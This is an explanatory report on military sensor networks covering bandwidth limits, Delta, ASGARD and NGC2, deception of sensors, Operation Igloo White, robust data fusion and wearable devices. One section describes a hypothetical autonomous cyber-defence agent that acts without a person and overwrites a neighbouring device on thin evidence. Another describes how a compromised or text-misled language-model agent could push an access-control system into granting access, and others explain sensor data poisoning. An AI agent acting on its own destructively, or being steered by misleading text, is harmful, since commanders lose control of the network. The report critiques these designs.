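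### Too much video for one channel

Suppose 500 cameras each produce 2 megabits of video per second (Mbit/s) and share a radio channel that can carry 10 Mbit/s. Together they produce 1,000 Mbit/s, so the data has to shrink a hundredfold. Each camera's share of the channel is 0.02 Mbit/s, which is too little for useful video but enough for dozens of short text alerts every second.

Relaying makes the shortage worse. If each message needs three hops and all the nodes are close enough to interfere with each other, each message occupies the channel three times, and the data then has to shrink by a factor of 300.

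The cameras could instead send a ten-second clip only when something moves. Each clip would be 20 megabits, so the channel could carry 30 a minute, or one from each camera about every 17 minutes. But an attack might set off 100 cameras at once, and their clips would take more than three minutes to send. The network would work better if it sent all the text alerts first, then still pictures, and video only when someone asks for it.

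During a British exercise in 2026, a temporary headquarters in a London Underground station processed about 10 terabytes of data a day, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. That averages about 930 Mbit/s, close to the output of the 500 cameras. Unlike a headquarters in London, a unit in a forest usually can't use cables.

### Too many relays in a row

If a message must pass through six relays that each forward it successfully 95% of the time, it arrives 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Adding a second route with six separate relays raises this to 93%, because both routes fail together only 7% of the time.

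If each relay retries once after a failure, its success rate rises to 99.75% and that of a single route to 98.5%, with only about 5% more transmissions. This works against brief interference, but a jammer that transmits continuously also blocks the second attempt.

The 93% figure also assumes that the routes fail independently. If a jammer blocks both routes a tenth of the time, they deliver only 84% of messages. If it instead reduces every relay's success rate to 70%, one route delivers 12% and two deliver 22%. A second route on a different frequency or through different terrain therefore helps more than one along the same valley.

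### Ways to send less

The most direct way to deal with scarce radio capacity is edge processing, which lets a camera send an alert instead of video. But small devices often lack the computing power to run a large neural network, so researchers have looked for ways to share the work.

A neural network processes data in a series of layers, and the output of a middle layer can be smaller than the original input. A device can run the first layers and send their output to a server, which runs the rest. Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Neurosurgeon*, built software that chooses where to split the network. They tested it with eight image, speech and language applications on a small Nvidia computer, using Wi-Fi and mobile phone networks. Compared with sending everything to the server, it produced results 3.1 times faster on average and up to 40.7 times faster, and cut the device's energy use by an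 average of 59.5%. For some applications, it was best not to split the network.

Compressive offloading, the prize-winning method from the IoBT REIGN alliance, also compresses what the device sends. In tests on image and speech recognition, *Deep Compressive Offloading* (Yao et al., 2020) measured delays two to four times shorter than with earlier methods of sharing the work, with a loss of about 1% in accuracy. Delays were up to 35 times shorter when the link was slow or crowded, though a crowded link is a milder problem than a jammed one.

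A device can also send only the data the task requires. In *Distributed Deep Neural Networks over the Cloud, the Edge and End Devices*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) trained a neural network for six cameras that filmed the same place from different angles. Each camera sent a short summary to a nearby node. If the combined summaries were clear enough to identify the object as a car, a bus or a person, the node classified it. Only the doubtful cases went to a more powerful server. This reduced the data sent more than twentyfold compared with sending raw images.

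The same network still identified more than 95% of objects correctly when any one of the six cameras failed, because their views overlapped. This backup is missing where only one camera covers a stretch of road. Fusion software can also work with partial inputs by setting a deadline. It then gives its best estimate from the reports that have arrived, with a wider margin of error, and corrects it when the others come in.

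None of these methods would be enough alone for the 500 cameras. A twentyfold reduction would leave 50 Mbit/s, five times what the channel can carry. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the six-camera test started from uncompressed images and the 500 cameras send compressed video. The cameras would also have to send nothing most of the time. If only an alert gets through, the commander can't check it against the picture.

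The digital twins proposed for allied networks would add to the load on those networks because they need frequent data from the real equipment. *Digital Twins* warns that the twins would compete with that equipment for computing power and radio capacity.

### Three systems in use or on trial

Ukraine, Britain and the United States each have software that combines such reports. Most published figures on this software come from the people who run or sell it.

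| System | What it connects | Claimed speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (Ukraine) | Drone video, sensor alerts and soldiers' reports | Under 12 seconds from a Zvook microphone to the screen | Daily use in war |
| ASGARD (UK) | Drones, radars, ground robots, soldiers and weapons | Hours cut to minutes | Exercises |
| Next Generation Command and Control (US) | Sensors, weapons, devices and more than 40 applications | Artillery fire "in seconds" | Exercises, including one with simulated electromagnetic attacks |

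Delta, which shows soldiers a shared map on a laptop, tablet or phone, has by far the strongest record, because Ukrainian troops have used it throughout the full-scale war while Russia jammed their radios. This wartime use shows that Delta works well enough to be useful, but not how much faster it makes a unit. The 12 seconds cover only the time data takes to get from a microphone to the map. The crew that sees the alert still has to find the drone and decide whether to fire.

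ASGARD, the British Army's AI-assisted targeting network, uses reports from "any sensor" to identify and rank targets and suggests weapons to use against them, according to Rozouvan in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*. The Ministry of Defence awarded contracts in January 2025, and British, French and Estonian troops used a prototype in Estonia that May. A wider Digital Targeting Web, which the government wants to deploy by 2027, is meant to link all the British services. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the concept strong but finds that its success depends on organisations and trust as well as technology.

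### The tenfold claim after Haraka Storm

In November 2026, ARX Robotics announced that it had connected a ground robot to the British Army's ASGARD network for the first time. The company had deployed two of its Gereon robots with the army's 4 Brigade at Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. The robots detected targets and sent the data to the network, and soldiers used a Gereon to watch a supply route. ARX said this made the army's "sense-decide-effect process" ten times faster, as West (2026) reported in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network*.

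New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* presented the figure as fact, but its only source was ARX, the company that makes the robot. Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) pointed out that ARX had published neither its method nor the times before and after. The company also hadn't explained which tasks AI performed. Without these details, outsiders can't tell what ARX measured. Brigadier Tom Robinson, who commands the brigade, praised the exercise in a statement that West quoted, but he didn't mention speed, so ARX is still the only source for the claim.

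A robot that reports directly to the network shortens detection and reporting, but not the flight time of a shell or drone. The whole sensor-to-effect loop can therefore become ten times faster only if the shortened stages took up at least 90% of the original time. That could be true if soldiers had previously read out positions over the radio and someone had retyped them. The gain would probably be smaller over a unit that already sent its reports digitally.

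The number ten also appeared in earlier claims about ASGARD, with a different meaning each time. In July 2025 an army spokesperson said the brigade could act "10 times faster and further" than a year before, according to DSEI Gateway's *UK trials Asgard digital targeting web* (2025). The government wants the army to become ten times more lethal within ten years. In June 2026 the head of the army, General Sir Roly Walker, said ASGARD would let a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, strike up to ten times as many targets in a day. He also said it had cut the planning of a corps operation from 72 hours to one, as Digi24 reported in *„Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru”*. Planning time, the number of targets and the time needed to hit a target are separate quantities, so these statements do not confirm one another.

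In an earlier trial, at Haraka Storm in 2025, soldiers used a Gereon to locate an armoured vehicle and sent its position to a headquarters so that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it receives a target, could hit it. Soldier's *UGVs put to the test* described this as one of several successful missions. A paper in the Bundestag lobby register, where the German parliament publishes submissions from lobbyists, reports 15 successes in 15 missions, each within a few minutes. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A system that failed 18% of the time would still succeed in all 15 missions about once in 20 trials.

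### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace its separate programs for artillery, supplies and airspace. NGC2's four layers are transport, integration, data and applications (Breaking Defense, *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, 2026). The transport layer moves data over satellites, ground radio and private 5G networks. The data layer lets applications from different companies use the same information.

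The defence company Anduril built a prototype from scratch with the 4th Infantry Division, while Lockheed Martin built one with the 25th by adapting an existing network. In an artillery exercise in 2025, soldiers using Anduril's version fired 26 missions beside crews with the older system. Anduril wrote that the crews with the older system struggled with delays while those using its prototype fired "digitally in seconds", but it gave no average times for either group.

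On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the army's chief technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, warned in an internal memo that the army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), which carried a Reuters report, the memo described several flaws:

- Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance.
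- The system kept no record of what users did, so the army could not trace misuse.
- It hosted applications from other companies that the army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". These flaws matter more in a system that pools data, because an intruder in the prototype might see everything instead of only supplies, as might happen in one of the old programs.

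Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner, Palantir, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, called the memo part of the process of finding and reducing such risks. *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (Myers, 2025) quoted another reply, that people should raise such concerns in a discussion and not in a memo. That is a complaint about how Chiulli reported the flaws and doesn't address whether he was right about them. A prototype only weeks old will have flaws, so Garciga's explanation is plausible, but none of these replies included results from a new security test.

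In August 2026 army leaders said that security had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded companies that failed to meet the security requirements, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The first claim is hard to reconcile with the memo, which described unchecked applications already running on the system.

In May 2026 Anduril ran a larger test of NGC2, on more than 160 computers near the simulated front and over 2,500 devices, under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attacks, as Military Times reported in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). In July the army tried it with a whole division in the Californian desert and declared it "ready to scale". The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, was more cautious, calling it "functional but not optimized", according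 to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The army said that the system had shortened the time between finding and striking targets, but it didn't say by how much, or publish how many messages got through the simulated attacks.

By late 2026 the army was moving from prototypes to wider use. In September, III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving a basic version of NGC2 (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific, was next. At the end of September, Anduril won a contract for the data layer, worth an initial $162.8 million and up to $1.8 billion over five years. Nine other companies are sharing $93.6 million to write applications (Military Times, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

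Anduril expects NGC2 to reach all of I Corps by the end of 2027, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, told reporters in October that the pace depended on money. The army had asked for $904 million for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not yet approved (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

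### Dependence on commercial satellites

Units in the Indo-Pacific can be thousands of miles apart, too far for a chain of ground radios. Satellites can connect units across such distances and over hills. In Ukraine, troops rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The Gereon robot also uses Starlink, along with other links, according to Janes. A Starlink terminal sends a narrow beam towards the sky, which makes it harder to jam from the ground than an ordinary radio.

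All Starlink terminals depend on the same company and much of the same software. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a fault in the internal software that runs its core network. According to Reuters, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down along the entire front and that some units had carried out missions without a video feed. He called for a wider range of communication links.

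Two units that each have a Starlink terminal therefore do not have independent routes, even if they are 50 kilometres apart. Delta has the same problem. In 2023 Ukraine's government allowed the army to keep Delta's servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, but soldiers then need an internet connection to reach them. If that connection fails, nearby units can still exchange short alerts over a slow ground radio, provided their devices store a copy of the map and can update it without the servers, but the radio cannot carry live video from dozens of drones.

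## How an enemy deceives or takes over the network

A command post can notice when jamming stops a sensor's reports. False reports are harder to notice because they arrive on time and in the right format, and the software combines them with the rest. An enemy can cause false reports by fooling a sensor that works correctly, taking over a node, disguising a target so that a neural network misclassifies it, or slowly changing what the software has learned to treat as normal.

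### Decoys, captured nodes, crafted inputs and poisoned data

A decoy, such as a loudspeaker playing engine noise near a microphone, gives a working sensor something misleading to detect. The microphone reports the noise correctly, so a search for damage or malware would find nothing. A camera pointed at the same spot would show no vehicle, so the enemy would also need a dummy truck.

A captured or hacked node can, for example, report a tank that doesn't exist or fail to report a real one driving past. In *Dynamic Connectivity Game for Adversarial Internet of Battlefield Things Systems*, Abuzainab and Saad (2017) expect enemies to take over nodes easily, because most are small, cheap devices without strong security.

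Crafted inputs work because a neural network adds up many small clues. Suppose a simple classifier takes the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. If every pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.02 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.02. If every pixel changes by 0.02 in the direction that raises the total, the total shifts by 2, a hundred times as much, though a person would hardly see the difference. On a battlefield, the enemy has to put the pattern on a real vehicle and make it work from many angles and in changing light, which is much harder. Having a copy of the classifier to practise on helps, and edge processing puts such copies inside devices that an enemy patrol could pick up.

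Data poisoning corrupts what the software learns. An enemy can plant misleading examples in the training data, a risk for any project that collects recordings from the internet, as Zvook did at first. The enemy can also shift the baseline the software treats as normal while it is in use, as Kott and colleagues warned. Suppose a road sensor raises the alarm when a night's traffic is more than 50% above the average of the previous 30 nights. If the average is 10 trucks, the threshold is 15. The enemy sends 14 trucks a night for 30 nights, which raises the threshold to 21, and then 20 a night for another 30, which raises it to 30. A convoy of 29 trucks can now pass without an alarm. The sensor's owner could compare traffic with a fixed figure, but a busy harvest would then set off false alarms.

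### Operation Igloo White

From late 1967 to the end of 1972, the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White in Laos, the first large test of a sensor network against an enemy who knew about it. The operation was meant to find trucks at night and under the trees as they carried supplies from North to South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of jungle roads.

The network had about 20,000 sensors, most of them dropped from aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Some hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up engines and voices. Others buried themselves in the ground and picked up vibrations, and one type detected sweat and urine. The sensors' batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping new ones.

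The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. Two IBM computers at the centre, the most powerful then available, matched each signal to the sensor's position on an electronic map. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts worked out its speed and direction and predicted where it would be. An airborne command post directed strike aircraft there, sometimes within five minutes. The sensors couldn't locate individual trucks, so the strike aircraft used weapons that covered a whole stretch of road.

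The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and tried to trigger false reports from others. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they drove animals along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees. The website The Ho Chi Minh Trail repeats stories, which it calls unverified, that they moved sensors or drove trucks in circles to imitate a large convoy. Wind, thunder and frogs also caused false alarms, and it is unclear how many false alarms came from deliberate deception.

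The operators learned to check one kind of sensor against another. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, describes later models with a microphone that analysts could switch on when the same device detected vibrations. In 1971 the centre tested 44 sensors that picked up electrical signals from petrol engines. Their readings matched those of nearby acoustic or seismic sensors about 80% of the time, but they missed diesel engines and registered lightning as ignition sparks.

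The North Vietnamese also avoided the sensors. They built one or two miles of new road a day, and some routes had no sensors. In 1972 their tanks came all the way down the trail undetected. They learned the Air Force's timetable too. Nalty notes that the daytime aircraft flew home in the late afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, and that convoys used the gap before the night patrols arrived.

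Officials disagreed about how many trucks the bombing destroyed. The Air Force claimed 6,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee pointed out that the last figure was far higher than the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. They wrote that officials generally took about 30% off the claims. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took 75% off, which would reduce the 20,000 to 5,000.

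The main difficulty was checking the results of a strike in the dark. Crews of one type of bomber claimed to have destroyed 363 of the 565 trucks they attacked, but in most cases no wreckage was left on the road, and the explosions blinded the bomber's camera. A truck that the North Vietnamese repaired could also have been counted twice. The historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. He thought this made the claims worth considering but did not prove them.

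Even if the totals were right, they would not show what the sensors contributed, because many crews found their own targets. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Air Force command in charge of the bombing, doubted that anyone could prove that sensor-directed night strikes had destroyed a single truck. Nalty concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy, although the electronic system cost about two billion dollars to set up and at least as much again to run. He attributes the limited effect to the jungle cover, North Vietnamese resilience, the limits of the technology and poor information about the trail.

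### Combining readings when some are false

Igloo White's aircraft dropped sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive the fall. Spare sensors can also protect against false readings, but only if the software combines their data correctly.

Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a vehicle and report 98, 100, 101, 102 and 400 metres. The last sensor is compromised. The average is about 160 metres, which is far from every correct reading. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 101. The median would still be 101 if the false reading were 4,000.

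The median also tolerates a second compromised sensor. If the sensor that reported 102 now reports 400 too, the middle value is still 101. But if three of the five report 400, the median is 400. To tolerate s compromised sensors, the network needs at least 2s + 1 sensors in total, so that the correct ones are always in the majority. A network of 101 sensors can tolerate 50 compromised ones.

This protection reduces accuracy somewhat. If all five sensors work correctly and their errors follow a bell curve, the median's typical error is about 20% larger than the average's. The enemy can also shift the median a little by reporting slightly wrong values, but the median stays within the range of the correct readings as long as those are in the majority.

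### Finding the compromised sensors

The median works because all five sensors measure the same thing. In a mixed network, one sensor may measure direction, another speed and another the combined noise of several vehicles. The software can't take a median of such different measurements.

It could instead assume that certain sensors are compromised, ignore them and check whether the rest agree. If 20 of 100 sensors are compromised, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20 to try. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 17,000 years to try them all. Cleverer methods solve many such problems quickly, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

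The problem becomes manageable when, for each unknown quantity, at least 2s + 1 sensors can each determine it alone. The software can then take the median of their estimates for each quantity in turn. For a moving target, the same condition applies to each independent component of its motion.

Whether a network has enough sensors therefore depends on how much they overlap, not on the network's total size. To withstand 20 compromised sensors in one area, the network needs 41 there that can each measure the same quantity. An army with 10,000 cameras is still badly protected on a road that only three of them can see, because two compromised cameras can outvote the third.

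A defender that finds a compromised node has to replace it or give its job to another node. Abuzainab and Saad simulated this as a game in which the attacker takes over one node per round and the defender responds by sending a new device or changing which node collects the data. Planning ahead while adapting to each attack cut the expected number of disconnected sensors by up to 43–46% compared with two simpler strategies. However, the defender in this game sees each attack before responding, and a real defender often could not if a captured sensor kept working but sent false reports.

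### Detecting intruders by their traffic

The messages malware sends or the power it uses can reveal its presence. Kott and colleagues proposed recording each device's normal power consumption and watching for changes. They also proposed setting up large numbers of fake devices to attract intruders.

*Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (Pasdar, Kasra Kermanshahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks at the size and timing of messages, so it doesn't have to decrypt them. A neural network scores traffic as harmless or hostile, and small add-on modules adapt it to each zone of the battlefield. A second network learns to reproduce normal traffic, and a large error suggests unusual activity. Zones share improvements to the software without sharing the traffic itself, which saves radio capacity.

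The researchers tested the detector on a public dataset of civilian network traffic, which they divided into four simulated military zones. They left three types of attack out of the main training data to see how well the detector handled unfamiliar attacks. The best version classified 83.16% of the records correctly but found only 67.86% of the hostile ones. With a second civilian dataset, the best accuracy was 71.64%.

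These results provide very little evidence about whether the detector can catch new attacks. According to the article, only 108 of roughly 160,000 test records came from the three types of attack left out of training. Missing all 108 would have lowered the detector's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in real use than in the test. About half of the test records were hostile, and 97.69% of the alarms were right. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the harmless records. At that rate, if only one record in a thousand were hostile, about 24 out of 25 alarms would be false.

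Pasdar and colleagues also assumed that every zone sends honest updates to the shared software, and left defences against poisoned updates to later research. An enemy who controlled one zone could send such updates to weaken the detector everywhere.

### Software that defends a device without waiting for a person

There will never be enough security experts at the front to examine every suspicious device, and jamming may cut a device off from remote help. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes how a software agent might defend a device by itself. The paper uses an invented scenario with illustrative times and does not test a working system.

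In the scenario, the agent detects suspicious activity and asks the command post what to do. It gets no answer within three seconds and asks the agents on two neighbouring devices. When they don't answer either, it moves the suspected malware into an isolated area where it can do no harm and the agent can watch it. One of the neighbours then sends a late reply with an invalid digital signature. The agent concludes that the enemy has taken over that neighbour and overwrites the agent there with a copy of itself. This all takes less than half a minute.

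The speed is attractive, but even rare false alarms add up across thousands of devices, as they do with microphones. Here, each false alarm can also trigger an automatic action. De Lucia and colleagues warn that such mistakes could block essential messages during a mission. They suggest that the agent could refer doubtful cases to a person, but heavy jamming might prevent it from reaching one.

The last step of the scenario carries its own risk, because an invalid signature may mean that the neighbour is compromised or that the enemy has forged a message in its name. If the message was forged, an agent that overwrote its neighbour would be attacking a healthy device on the enemy's behalf. The agent would need further evidence first, such as a direct check of the neighbour's software.

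### Zero trust

Many networks check a device when it joins and trust it afterwards. A zero-trust network checks every request, including those from devices already inside. The US Army's NGC2 prototype did roughly the opposite in 2025, letting any authorised user open all the data.

In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tried to automate these checks with AI agents that all run on the language model Llama 3.1. Agents that check identities, digital certificates and known threats can each refuse a request outright. If none does, other agents check things such as the device's software and the user's permissions. The system then averages the agents' trust scores, giving more weight to agents that report more confidence, and grants access if the average reaches a threshold. In one example, a simulated drone used a copied certificate to request data from a command server in the same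 zone. The system refused because another session was already using that certificate.

The test used a simulated network and 160 invented requests, half of which the system should have refused. The agents decided 95% of the requests correctly. An ordinary program that applied the same rules as a series of if-then statements got all 160 right. It took less than a millisecond per request, while the agents took 46 to 134 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 6.7 kilometres in 134 seconds.

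Roy and colleagues report that the agents wrongly granted three of the 80 requests they should have refused, but their results table adds up to 78 requests to refuse and 82 to grant, so the exact error rates are uncertain. They acknowledge that the prototype is too slow for real-time use but argue that agents could judge new situations that no written rule covers. They may be right, but the test didn't show this because existing rules covered every request in it.

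They also claim that a compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. Their formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three agents each give a request a trust score of 0.6 with a confidence of 0.5. The average is 0.6, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 refuses access. If a compromised fourth agent adds a score of 1 with a confidence of 1, the weighted average rises to 0.76 and the system grants access. The median of the four scores would still be 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the system against text written to mislead the language model.

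Even perfect zero trust would establish only who is sending a report and whether the device is in order. A microphone with a valid certificate and clean software would pass every check while reporting engine noise that an enemy was playing through a loudspeaker.

### Large numbers and identical devices

Kott and colleagues expected the network's size and variety to protect it because "lying consistently is difficult". This argument is convincing for decoys, since an enemy faking a convoy would have to produce the right sounds, vibrations and heat at the right places and times. It is less convincing for captured nodes, because one program controlling many of them could calculate a consistent set of false reports.

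Large numbers of devices also help only if the enemy has to take over each one separately. Suppose 21 sensors measure the same thing, and the enemy has an independent 10% chance of taking over each one. The enemy would then gain a majority about once in 700,000 attempts. But if all 21 run the same software, and the enemy has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that works on all of them, the chance of gaining a majority is 10%, and adding another thousand identical sensors would not reduce it.

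Using sensors with different designs helps more. If the 21 sensors are split into three groups of seven, each running different software, the enemy needs flaws in at least two of the three designs. The chance of that is 2.8%, provided the designs don't share a component with the same flaw. Shared components are easy to overlook. For example, the agents in the zero trust experiment have separate tasks, but a text that misled the language model behind one of them might also mislead the others.

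Factories keep sensors cheap partly by making thousands of identical copies. Three designs cost more to develop than one, and each needs its own spare parts and security updates.

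## What soldiers wear: displays, health sensors and exoskeletons

Soldiers can wear devices that are part of the network. A headset shows them what other sensors have found, and sensors in a shirt can send their heart rate to a medic. Worn devices add to the soldier's load, and someone has to keep their batteries charged. A display also takes up some of the wearer's attention.

### How a headset puts data over the view

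An augmented-reality headset draws symbols over the wearer's view of the real world. If the network reports a drone 300 metres east and 400 metres north of a soldier, the headset's computer calculates that the drone is 500 metres away, 37 degrees clockwise from north. If the soldier is facing 30 degrees, the computer draws a symbol 7 degrees right of centre. It has to repeat the calculation many times a second because the soldier's head keeps moving.

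A compass error of 2 degrees shifts a symbol 500 metres away by about 17 metres, which may be enough to mark the wrong house. Errors in the soldier's own position matter more at close range. If satellite navigation places the soldier 5 metres too far to one side, the symbol for a comrade 20 metres away will be off by 14 degrees. If the display lags by a twentieth of a second while the head turns at 100 degrees a second, the symbols trail 5 degrees behind the view. This lag can also make people feel sick.

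### The IVAS trials

The US Army's largest attempt at such a headset was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft developed from its HoloLens goggles. The army expected to spend up to $21.9 billion on it over a decade, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

*Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, describes what each soldier wore: a see-through display with thermal and low-light cameras, a computer, a radio and three batteries. The radio shared data within an infantry company. A separate short-range link sent the picture from the rifle's sight to the display, so a soldier could aim without putting an eye to the rifle.

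In May and June 2022, an infantry company tested the headset in North Carolina. It ran two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its usual equipment. The soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with both sets of equipment. The company was more successful on missions without IVAS. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and took longer to engage them.

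Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea, eyestrain or neck strain. More than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms within three hours, according to the summary that Stars and Stripes described. If both figures refer to the same group, at least two in five soldiers on these three-day missions had symptoms within three hours.

Soldiers also complained of poor night vision, a narrow field of view and difficulty telling friend from foe. Failures that disabled the whole system were becoming less frequent over the longer term, but failures of essential functions were not.

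The comparison is limited because three missions are too few to say much about mission success and the soldiers knew their old equipment better. DOT&E also published no hit counts, so the size of the difference on the range is unknown. Soldiers and their leaders said that IVAS helped them navigate and coordinate their movements. The army's head of acquisition, Doug Bush, thought that "physical impairment" overstated the problem, but he accepted that comfort and fit needed significant improvement.

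The army then tried to fix the headset. In the Task & Purpose article *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*, a spokesperson said that a later version, IVAS 1.2, had sufficiently improved reliability and night vision but cost too much to mass-produce. No independent test confirmed the improvement. DOT&E noted that the fiscal 2024 trials of IVAS 1.2 did not recreate realistic combat conditions, and the army cancelled a realistic trial planned for April 2025. The army also told DOT&E that it would not test, produce or field any version of IVAS again.

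By then it had nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions. They are going into storage, apart from some that the army may use for tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. GAO put the cost of the programme, including development, at $1.8 billion, or about $180,000 for each headset produced. Soldiers on the US-Mexico border have worn the more than 400 prototypes of IVAS 1.2 as stand-ins for the next headset.

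### The successors in late 2026

That next headset is part of the Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC) programme. Anduril, the start-up Rivet and Elbit Systems of America are building prototypes.

Anduril took over the IVAS contract from Microsoft in 2025. Its first SBMC design, made with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley, is a pair of display glasses with a bar of night-vision sensors that folds down over them. Soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tried it in the summer of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Quay Barnett, who runs this part of Anduril's business, said the company did not think the bar was the right solution for night use. The second design will put digital night vision closer to the eye, with a field of view about 70% wider than current goggles have. Anduril plans to deliver 170 prototypes,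 and tests should begin in early 2027.

Rivet has made lighter smart glasses and delivered its first 70 prototypes, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The glasses can show a soldier repair steps, navigation data and targeting data. Rivet eventually wants wearers to direct drones through AI agents using ordinary speech. Elbit joined the SBMC effort later and planned to deliver and test its prototypes in 2026, a company official said in Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*.

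The manufacturer L3Harris has proposed a more cautious design. It is adding Anduril's network software to a night-vision goggle that the army already uses, and planned to have a prototype ready for an army exercise in summer 2026, according to Janes. That goggle was among the equipment that soldiers preferred to IVAS in 2022.

Anduril is also developing a separate headset, EagleEye, which it hopes to supply to special forces first. It moves the battery from the helmet into the chest armour plate (Nieberg, 2026, *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate*). This should reduce neck strain, although the soldier still carries the weight.

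The army could choose a design for production in fiscal 2028, according to Barnett. Members of Congress want to look at the programme before then. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program* describes a draft provision in which a House subcommittee asks GAO to examine how the army is buying the headsets.

### Does a display relieve attention or overload it?

Manufacturers argue that headsets distract soldiers less than handheld-style displays. Many US soldiers now wear a smartphone-like device strapped to the chest and have to look down to read the map. Grant Hartanov of Anduril told Nieberg that EagleEye lets soldiers keep their heads up and their hands on their rifles "without being distracted on the battlefield".

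However, a soldier can look straight at something and still not notice it. Researchers have studied this problem in pilots, who have used head-up displays for decades. In a NASA simulator study, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) had airline pilots land with such a display, and two of the pilots failed to notice an aircraft blocking the runway. In *Costs and Benefits of Head-Up Display Use*, Fadden, Ververs and Wickens (1998) pooled the results of many experiments. Pilots with head-up displays generally followed their flight path better and noticed expected events sooner, but they were slower to notice unexpected ones.

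If this carries over to infantry, a headset would help a soldier follow a route or find a target that the network has reported, but it could make the soldier slower to see an enemy that no sensor has detected. In a wood or a ruined town, where sensors miss a lot, that loss would outweigh the gain. The IVAS trial can't show whether infantry are affected this way, because poor night vision and a narrow field of view could explain the slower shooting even if the soldiers weren't overloaded.

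Designers can reduce the risk by showing less. Anduril has added a control that immediately clears the display, and Barnett said that some functions that took 21 button clicks now take two. This makes information easier to reach, but someone still has to decide which symbols appear automatically. A fair test would measure how quickly soldiers spot an enemy who is missing from the network's map, with and without the display.

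### From body sensor to server: CAPSARII

Health sensors on the body send data in the other direction, from the soldier to the network. CAPSARII, a project that the European Defence Fund finances, aims to monitor fatigue and stress in pilots and ground soldiers. Its partners come from four EU countries and Norway. Bozzi, Celidonio and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring*, describe how the data should travel:

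1. Sensors in clothing measure heart rate, breathing, muscle activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. Others record movement, temperature and gases.
2. A small processor on the body collects the readings, encrypts them and looks for signs of trouble. The textile sensors are too simple to protect themselves, so the design treats them as untrusted and puts the security in this processor.
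3. A mesh network links the squad's devices to an edge node, a nearby computer that combines the signals and raises an alert if a soldier seems exhausted or in danger.
4. The edge node sends selected data to a server, which stores it and searches for patterns across many soldiers and missions.
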